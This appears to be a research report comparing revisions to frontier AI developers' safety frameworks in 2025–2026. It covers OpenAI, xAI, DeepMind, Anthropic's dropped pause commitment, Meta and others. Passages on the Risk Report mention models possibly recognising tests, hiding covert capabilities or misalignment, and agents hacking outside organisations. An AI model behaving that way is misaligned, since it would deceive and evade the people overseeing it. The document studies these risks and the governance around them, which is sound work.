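| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | None promised | Yes: OpenAI prefers continuous testing by red teams |

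The change in the first row is larger than it looks. The old sentence was a commitment to governments and researchers. Version 2 still mentions outsiders, but it lets OpenAI decide when it wants their help.

OpenAI also strengthened some parts. The old "critical" threshold for cyberattacks required a model to find serious flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could do. The new one requires flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model would reach sooner. In biology, OpenAI now compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021, so the spread of other companies' chatbots cannot raise the baseline. It also promises to halt the development of any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. But helping an expert create a new kind of biological threat no longer counts toward the "High"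 threshold. It counts only toward "Critical", and only if the threat is "highly dangerous".

### xAI

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version on 20 August. Stelling and colleagues found that in the draft the company had committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version they found only that xAI "may also provide" such teams, or government agencies, with unredacted copies of its publications. Outsiders who had been going to attack the safeguards might now get to read about them.

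Zhu instead treats the sentence about unredacted copies as a separate disclosure commitment and traces the testing commitment to another passage. He still counts the testing commitment as weakened, because who does the testing changed. The two studies differ on which sentence replaced the old one, but both find that the promise of external testing had gone.

Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had changed "would" in its draft to "may" in the final version throughout the passages they compared. In the draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but in the final version it wrote only that it "may notify" them.

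The draft also had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI could argue that the draft was not binding and that it had since found better measures, but it gave no public explanation. Zhu searched for a changelog, post or statement about the revision and found none. The sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but a public explanation would have let readers consider a different reason.

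Two days after publishing the August file, xAI replaced it. In the new version, xAI removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from the organisations it said it had worked with to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. The deleted text described past work rather than a commitment, so its removal does not count as a weakening.

### Google DeepMind

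DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025. The revision widened the framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. It also expanded the treatment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Stelling and colleagues found that DeepMind was the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four risk domains they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research.

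However, it weakened its first threshold for automated research. In version 2.0, as Zhu quotes it, the threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. In version 3.0, it applies to a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates".

The loss of the dates is more serious than the loss of the number, which has received most of the attention but may be the least important part of the change. By Zhu's own rule, an "e.g." merely illustrates, so removing "2x" might not have been material on its own. While the baseline was 2020–2024, AI could speed up research in 2026 without changing it. "Historical rates" can include those faster years, so the bar may rise as AI speeds up research.

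DeepMind, which said it had "sharpened" its definitions, also removed the word "can" from this threshold. The old threshold applied as soon as a model was able to produce the acceleration, but the new one applies only once someone has used the model to do so. An if-then commitment is supposed to have safeguards ready before the danger arrives, but the new threshold isn't met until it has arrived.

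Other passages became less specific:

- DeepMind had named three councils that might review its decisions, including its AGI Safety Council, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". An outsider can no longer ask whether the right council approved a release.
- It had said that a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. It now said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".
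- It had listed the information it would use to monitor released models, such as incidents of misuse and the results of further tests. It now referred only to "post-market monitoring".
- It merged two thresholds for cyberattacks, which had included quantitative benchmarks, into one.

Version 3.0 also introduced a competitor clause. When deciding whether to release a model, DeepMind may now consider how much risk the model adds compared with what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues found no method for weighing this. By Zhu's stricter standard, DeepMind's announcement did not fully identify any of the weakenings in the revision.

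Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind now all had such a clause, which makes collective weakening a more concrete worry. If one of them lowers its safeguards, the other two can argue that their own models add less risk than before, and may lower theirs too. That strengthens the same argument for the first. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would slow the weakening of its own safeguards but not stop it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, warns that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers. That is a reason to have some exception, but not to leave the method unspecified.

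xAI's revision came 18 days after the EU duties began to apply, and DeepMind's came seven weeks after. As signatories to the EU Code, both owed the AI Office a changelog for any update to the framework they used to comply with it. The public does not know what they submitted. It can see that the start of the duties did not keep two signatories from weakening their published frameworks, or lead xAI to explain itself publicly. But the AI Office could not yet impose fines, so this was a test of duties without penalties.

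### How strong were the frameworks to begin with?

A weakening matters more if the original commitment was substantial. The fullest evidence on how substantial the commitments were comes from Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards and monitoring) and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

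| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
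| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The Anthropic score is for version 2.2. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is worth remembering when looking at G42's third place.

These figures are low partly because the standard comes from industries that had decades to develop their practices, and some of the methods it requires may not yet exist for AI. A fairer comparison is with a framework that combined the best score any developer achieved on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Companies have long had boards and auditors, so the state of the science is unlikely to explain that gap.

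Developers had once promised more in some of their weakest areas. No developer scored above 10 per cent on looking for unknown kinds of risk, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the beta version of OpenAI's framework had included a dedicated workstream for it. Outside scrutiny was also weak, and no developer promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

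xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the two had reduced the specificity or strength of some commitments "without clear justification". They allow that the companies may have learned that the old commitments were badly designed, or may have changed only what they disclose. DeepMind finished one point behind Meta overall, and the study attributes this partly to discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which DeepMind had introduced in September.

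However, Stelling and colleagues list lower marks on only five of the 65 criteria for xAI and four for DeepMind. A developer can therefore give up an important commitment with little effect on its total score, especially if the criterion carries little weight or the old wording had earned few marks. Someone who followed only the overall scores could easily miss a revision like DeepMind's, which made the threshold for automated research depend on an acceleration that had already happened.

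## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

On 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and gave up what remained of its commitment to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Its main argument was that if one careful developer paused, less careful competitors would set the pace. Anthropic and its supporters also argued that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the threat of a pause discouraged honesty about crossing them, and that no single company could achieve the security the old policy would eventually have required. Those three arguments matter only if a pause would harm the company badly, which it would do mainly because rivals would carry on. They therefore depend on the argument about competition more than Anthropic's presentation suggests.

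### What went and what stayed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had softened the rule behind that sentence in 2024, and the sentence no longer appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For each capability threshold, the new policy has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and another for what "a frontier developer should" do. Anthropic declines to commit to the second column unilaterally, and much of what it used to promise is now listed there.

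Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a review published by the research organisation GovAI, itemise the main losses.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | No training or deployment until safeguards make the risk acceptable | No general rule |
| Future safeguard levels | Two levels beyond current models | The next level only |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds, as ASL-4 | Recommended to the whole industry |
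| A model that can replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must write an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Cyberattacks | Under "active assessment" | Not covered |

Anthropic gave up little by dropping the more distant safeguard levels, because it had never clearly defined them. Dropping the affirmative case was a bigger loss. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The new Risk Reports continue that practice,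 but they only have to describe the risk, however high it is. An affirmative case could fail, because it had to show that Anthropic had made the risk acceptable.

Anthropic did not explain why it removed radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Williams and Freund suggest it may no longer expect them to cause a catastrophe. Omitting cyberattacks had become harder to justify by December, when the European Commission was questioning Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

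Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and still commits to "maintain or improve" them. They include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters. Anthropic will also apply protections at least as strong to models that could help create novel weapons, a danger it had previously expected to require ASL-4. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because if-then commitments are meant to settle what happens with models that do not exist yet.

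### What Anthropic added

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, assess the overall level of risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees that elects most of the directors) must approve the report. When the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must also describe its efforts to press for regulation. These rules amount to a competitor clause that lets Anthropic go ahead because others have, provided it admits this publicly.

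Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything except confidential information. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended these narrow conditions by saying that no established organisations do this work, but he conceded that the requirement should ideally apply sooner.

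The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades itself on them. By 2 April it had met two, launching research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met a harder goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. It had built an internal method for breaking its own weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty combined. When Anthropic set this goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. So the Roadmap has produced real work, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

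Finally, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
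- If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund welcome the pledge to match better safeguards and want other companies to copy it. Karnofsky expects less from these commitments, which he sees as signals of intent rather than a solution to the coordination problem.

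### Was the pause ever unconditional?

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

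The old texts support him only in part. The pause was close to unconditional in 2023 and became conditional in October 2024. Williams and Freund trace the escape clause back to version 1.0, where it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. An ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified. From version 2.0, the clause applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act.

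The power to amend a policy also differs from a condition in it. People who read a condition know in advance when a promise will lapse and can decide how far to rely on it, whereas a power to amend lets them know only that the promise might lapse.

Anthropic's staff often made the promise sound firmer than the text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects examples. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and quoted the policy as evidence. He now says he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed they would not change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another employee, Drake Thomas, says he was among those who acted poorly by presenting the commitments as ironclad.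 Thomas also says that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. If so, Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 while staff were already considering a different kind of policy.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he credits it for announcing this before it needed to break them. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, but that Anthropic should still answer for having made it. These judgements are compatible, and the record supports both. The damage extends beyond the pause, because readers of version 3.0 now have to ask how long its new commitments will last. Mowshowitz would replace "committed" with "intending".

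### The argument from competition

Anthropic wants to be ready for a situation in which it pauses, rivals with weak safeguards carry on, and it loses the ability to do useful safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He does not see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which one side's restraint might persuade the other to hold back too.

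If Karnofsky is right about the rivals, Anthropic would be unwise to promise to stop regardless of what they did. But version 2.2 did not require that, since it already contained the escape clause. The change was in the starting point. Previously, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

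The starting point matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which it says will happen often. The old wording kept the strong safeguards in place when there was doubt, but the new wording lets Anthropic proceed. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, in which case it can hardly argue that it is adding little to a risk others have already created.

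A pause might also change what other people do. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He also thinks the leader in a race is best placed to propose a draw. No developer has tested either prediction with a long pause.

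The closest evidence comes from November 2026, when Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it also delayed its next model's pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of development, by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to be short, so this is poor evidence about a pause lasting years. But it does suggest that Anthropic's framework could have kept a commitment to short delays without ruining the company.

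Williams and Freund also object that a company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written in February that no regulation requiring pauses was close. His claim is too strong, because the EU Code already commits signatories to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, although they set the criteria themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards the critics. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could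 not be built safely. Lifland disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

### Ambiguous thresholds and the reluctance to declare them

Anthropic had hoped to use the crossing of a threshold as evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But a company that isn't sure whether its model has crossed a threshold can't persuade anyone else. This is a good reason to stop expecting thresholds to produce agreement, but a weaker reason to stop attaching strict consequences to them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether they were necessary, and it now describes the burden as reasonable. Acting under that kind of uncertainty becomes hard to defend only when the required response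 is far more burdensome, such as a pause of several years.

Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that removing firm thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

The argument about incentives is more persuasive. Williams and Freund describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. Karnofsky expects more honest reports from a company that does not face "excessive/unreasonable" consequences for its own findings. This amounts to conceding that Anthropic could not be relied on to judge its own models when the stakes were high. The obvious remedy is an outside judge, but Anthropic continued to judge its own models and reduced the consequences of its findings instead.

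Williams and Freund prefer an open retreat to using the old escape clause, partly because the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Some of that incentive remains in Version 3.0, because Anthropic can still make this argument in a Risk Report, though it must also acknowledge the absolute level of risk.

### Security that one company cannot achieve

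Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. If so, no company should promise unilaterally to reach SL5.

But the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations for novel weapons and automated research is roughly SL4, which Williams and Freund equate with the old ASL-4. RAND's remark about SL5, one level higher, doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. Karnofsky explained that he saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed thieves within about two years, when Anthropic might need to, unless it paused development or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar. Anthropic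 could perhaps have reached that standard by slowing down, but it did not want to slow down while others continued, so the argument about security depends on the argument from competition.

Anthropic could instead have kept the name ASL-4 and defined it weakly. It says it considered making the higher levels easy to meet but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since readers are much less likely to notice a redefined safeguard level than a missing one.

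### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next four and a half months. It mostly strengthened the rules about who oversees its reports, and mostly narrowed the conditions that trigger its commitments.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Adds a second way to cross the automated-research threshold | Rules out an easier reading of that threshold |
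| 3.2, 29 April | The Trust can demand an external review, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Nothing of substance |
| 3.3, 26 May | A novel weapon counts if its harm would be comparable to COVID-19, not "far beyond" it | The model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, not just help significantly |
| 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | The automated-research threshold narrows again, fewer staff see unredacted reports, and outside reviewers may each see only part of one |

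Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guarantees the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 gave it to all staff with regular clearance. This change to internal transparency is larger than it looks, because any of those staff could object if the public version left out something important. Anthropic explains that some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. That is reasonable, but 200 people will be a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

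The scope of the reports also narrowed. Version 3.0 required them to cover an unreleased model if it posed significantly greater risks than the public models under any of the policy's thresholds. By version 3.4, only risks from misalignment and automated research triggered this requirement. An internal model much better than the public ones at designing biological weapons would no longer need a report for that reason alone, even though employees could misuse it or thieves could steal it.

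Anthropic has struggled most with the threshold for automated research. In version 3.0 of its policy, the threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the pace of progress, which is usually harder to double, and compares it with a new baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In a footnote's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. The threshold would also be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

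Version 3.4 adds another baseline. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI and also twice as fast as the fastest extended period it has seen without significant AI help. Suppose the best past pace was a ninefold gain per year, progress without AI would since have slowed to threefold, and AI keeps it at ninefold. This would pass the numerical test in version 3.1, because two years of threefold gains multiply to ninefold, but fail the one in version 3.4, which would require an 81-fold gain in a year.

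Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this example progress is only holding steady. That reasoning is coherent, but AI would already be doing about half the work of advancing AI, and progress would jump if whatever was slowing the rest of the field went away. Anthropic also uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model, so narrowing it also narrowed the company's duty to seek external review and its promises to delay.

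Even so, Anthropic soon declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty, since a company facing a pause would have had a strong reason to wait for proof.

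The declaration also shows what Anthropic gave up. Version 3.0's threshold came from the higher of the old policy's two automated-research thresholds. People at Anthropic generally understood that higher threshold to require security against state-backed thieves. Crossing the threshold now requires security research, better monitoring inside the company, alignment tests, stronger red-teaming, and Risk Reports with external review. The external review may not be due yet, because it applies to reports on a "highly capable" model. A day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

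Anthropic's most direct response came outside the framework, in Amodei's November essay. He promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. Someone with access to the company's records could at least check whether it kept this promise, whereas the pause language added to the framework in version 3.1 is not specific enough to check. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. The word "consider" is on the third of four rungs on Zhu's ladder.

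### Can Risk Reports replace a binding commitment?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment alone and argues claim by claim that the risk from it is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report is much more detailed than the few vague pages that critics feared would be enough to satisfy a duty to report.

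The argument rests partly on Anthropic's claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which a model would need to cause harm unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. But it accepts that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, or might change suddenly as models grow, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic redacted the public version, so outsiders cannot check all of its evidence.

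The old policy had no equivalent of this review, and readers could not have reached METR's conclusion about monitoring from the public report alone. The review also came before Anthropic had declared the threshold that can make one compulsory. The new system is therefore a better source of information than the old one.

It is a much weaker restraint. To the extent that the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that finding will become less reassuring as models improve, which is the situation the pause was meant for. Anthropic must ask its reviewers to publish their disagreements, but it does not have to change anything in response. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic could have published its disagreement and carried on without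 breaking its policy.

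## What did other developers change in 2026?

Five developers other than Anthropic revised their frameworks between 30 December 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI promised to revise its own. Microsoft and Naver mostly weakened theirs, as did xAI in the second of its two revisions. Google DeepMind mostly strengthened its framework. Meta added far more than it removed, but it softened the consequences for its most dangerous models. Several of the new texts follow SB 53 or the EU Code closely. Developers strengthened some promises that fell short of those rules and, in at least one case, weakened a promise that went beyond them.

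Zhu compared each revised framework with its predecessor, commitment by commitment.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Revision account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 30 December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | Changelog |
| Meta version 2, 7 April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Changelog |
| Google DeepMind version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Changelog |
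| xAI, 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Naver version 2.0, 7 July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | Prose description |

The "weakened" column includes commitments that the developer deleted or moved. A new commitment counts as added even if it is weak, such as a sentence that begins "we may".

### xAI drops its numerical limits

xAI published its December framework two days before SB 53 took effect and stated in it that the document complied with the new law. It changed little apart from the title, and because of the date it did not owe California a justification for what it did change.

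In that document, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model's dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The model also could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry from an internal set xAI had built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. xAI planned to add more limits of this kind.

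Six months later it had removed both. In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable" after allowing a safety margin. The framework doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

The MASK limit was a weak safeguard because it allowed a model to lie almost half the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which criticised the August 2025 version with the same limit, also objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". But outsiders could run the test themselves and check whether xAI had kept to the limit. The other limit was probably the greater loss, even though outsiders could not check it, because it directly addressed help with making weapons.

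xAI also became less specific about its methods. In December it named four tests of dangerous knowledge and skill that it used, including one on practical virology and one on hacking. In June it wrote that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for weapons risks and named none. The December text listed the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's filters were meant to block, such as getting round controls on restricted supplies. The June text refers to "critical steps" without listing them. It also has no counterpart to a December section on what xAI might publish, which included test results and the share of its code that its own models write.

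The AI Office may still hold some of this detail, including limits that the public can no longer see. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which requires measurable capability tiers for four risks. xAI says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't publish those tiers.

The June framework is stronger in other respects:

- xAI will carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.
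- It now covers harmful manipulation, citing the EU Code.
- Its rule on acceptable risk applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it. In December it had set acceptance criteria only for deployment, and had suggested that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk that a benchmark revealed.
- It promises to keep a written security goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. In December it had claimed only to be able to stop a "motivated non-state actor".
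- It no longer relies on refusals alone to prevent cyberattacks. In December it justified doing so by saying that its models were less capable hackers than a human professional. By June it accepted that frontier models could give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it added filters and monitoring.

In the last of these changes, xAI responded to better models by promising more. It could have presented the change that way, and could have defended removing the MASK limit by arguing that the test was poor. It did neither, and Zhu found no changelog, post or statement about the June revision or any earlier one.

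This time, xAI's failure to publish a justification may have been unlawful. SB 53 gave large developers 30 days to justify a material modification publicly, and xAI had replaced its only numerical release limits. But the June document does not mention SB 53, so the Attorney General would first have to establish that it had replaced the December document as xAI's framework under Californian law.

### How a legal minimum can lower a promise

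xAI also changed what it says about reporting emergencies. In December it wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat if it decided that this was warranted. In June it wrote that it "will" give the authorities its incident reports "when reportable under applicable laws and regulations". On Zhu's ladder the verb has risen from the third rung to the first. But xAI now promises only what the law already requires, so the firmer verb adds nothing except a public acknowledgement of the duty.

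Microsoft lowered one commitment from above the legal minimum to the minimum itself. In the first version of its framework, published in February 2025, Microsoft promised an explicit discussion "every six months" of how the framework might need to improve. A year later it changed this to "at least every twelve months". Microsoft's changelog, quoted by Zhu, gives the reason as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

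The new interval matches the yearly reviews in SB 53 and the EU Code, but those are minimums, so Microsoft could have complied with both while keeping its promise of a discussion every six months. In the changelog, Microsoft wrote only that it was "adjusting" the schedule, so a reader would need the old text to learn that the discussions had become less frequent.

A company might lower a promise to the level of the law for several reasons. The most direct is liability. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own framework, so if Microsoft relies on this document in California, it could face a penalty for missing a discussion that no law would otherwise have required, and it gets no legal credit for keeping the stronger promise. A company that must already run a yearly review for regulators may also see little point in running a second process on a different schedule. Finally, before these laws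 existed, critics could compare a company's promise only with its rivals' promises or its own earlier ones. Now the company can answer that it does what the law requires.

Microsoft did not give up much. The old promise only required a discussion, not any changes, and the words "at least" allow for more frequent discussions. As a signatory to the EU Code, Microsoft must also reassess its framework early in some circumstances. Still, a year is a long time between scheduled discussions in a field where Anthropic published five new versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026.

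Microsoft named the law as its reason for lowering its promise, and developers rarely give such direct evidence of why they changed a commitment. Still, one case does not establish a general pattern, and companies also weakened their frameworks in 2024 and 2025 for reasons other than the law.

### Meta makes its thresholds easier to reach and softens the consequences

Under Meta's first framework, a "high" rating meant "Do not release" and a "critical" rating meant "Stop". In version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta reported this weakening more plainly than most developers have, listing both changes in the changelog and adding that "All thresholds now permit proceeding with sufficient mitigations".

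The change to the "high" rating is smaller than it looks from the labels. Under the old text, Meta also had to reduce such a model's risk to moderate levels, which implied that it might release the model afterwards. The new text allows release only if Meta has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Zhu counts the change as a weakening but notes that it also partly strengthens the commitment.

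The change to the "critical" rating matters more, because it concerns whether Meta keeps building the model. An outsider could understand and check the earlier instruction to "stop". Under version 2, Meta may continue if it has finished its risk assessments and its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. That condition is demanding as written, but the summary table in the same document sets a looser one, requiring only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that Meta decides what is acceptable.

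Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in it. Now it is whether the model would "substantially contribute", which means only being a material factor. A model that made an attack much easier, but was not essential to it, is more likely to count under the new test. This gives Meta a reasonable defence for softening the consequences, because keeping the order to stop at the lower threshold would have forced it to abandon models whose risks it could control. That defence holds only to the extent that the safeguards work, which Meta judges itself.

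Meta did not make this argument in its changelog, which lists what changed but gives almost no reasons. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, by contrast, explained at length why the pause was removed but did not list every commitment removed with it. Meta's changelog also has no entries between February 2025 and April 2026, so it omits the unannounced edits Meta made in March 2025.

Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" but does not mention the softer consequences. Meta published it together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. The announcement does not give the model's risk rating before safeguards, which would have shown whether the old rule barred its release.

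"More rigorous" is nonetheless a fair description of much of the document. Meta added 57 commitments, more than any other developer in any revision that Zhu traced. The most important are these:

- a third risk domain, loss of control, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons;
- a published report on the risks of each new frontier model, with the test results and the reasons for releasing it;
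- regular assessments of the risk from models that Meta uses only internally, with summaries for the authorities "as appropriate";
- a published description of how its models should behave, and tests of whether they do;
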